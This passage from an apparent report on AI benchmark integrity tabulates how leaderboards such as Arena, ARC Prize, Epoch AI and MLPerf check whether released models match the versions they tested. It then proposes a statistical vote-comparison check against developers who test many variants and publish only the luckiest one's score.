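| Arena, early listing | The developer confirms it; the rules name no checker | Before the score appears | Removal until Arena re-evaluates the model |
| Arena, launch after private testing | No separate check; Arena collects fresh votes | After launch | No specific penalty; the score is preliminary at first |
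| ARC Prize, o3 | OpenAI disclosed the difference; ARC Prize retested | At release and within a week | A new label and separate scores |
| Epoch AI, o3 | Epoch AI ran its own test | Two days after release | A second published score |
| Artificial Analysis | It runs its own tests and names the configuration | At the time of the test | No fixed penalty; the label shows the settings |
| MLPerf, preview systems | The company resubmits; competitors review | Usually the next round | MLPerf invalidates the preview result |

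MLPerf's rule requires a company to deliver the performance it advertised, but not to prove that two systems are identical. Performance is easier to check than identity and closer to what a customer cares about. However, a different product can pass if it performs as well, so the rule would be a poor way to confirm that safety results still apply.

Arena could do something similar with votes it already collects, by comparing a model's private score with a score based only on votes cast after launch. If each score rested on 3,000 votes and the model was unchanged, chance would produce a drop of more than about 15 points one time in 20. A developer that released a much less popular variant than the one it tested would almost certainly fail this check.

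Many developers that had picked the luckiest of a large number of variants would also fail this test. The highest-scoring of 50 identical variants would have a private score about 14 points too high on average, and would fail nearly half the time. This would give developers a reason to test fewer variants, even if Arena never set a cap.
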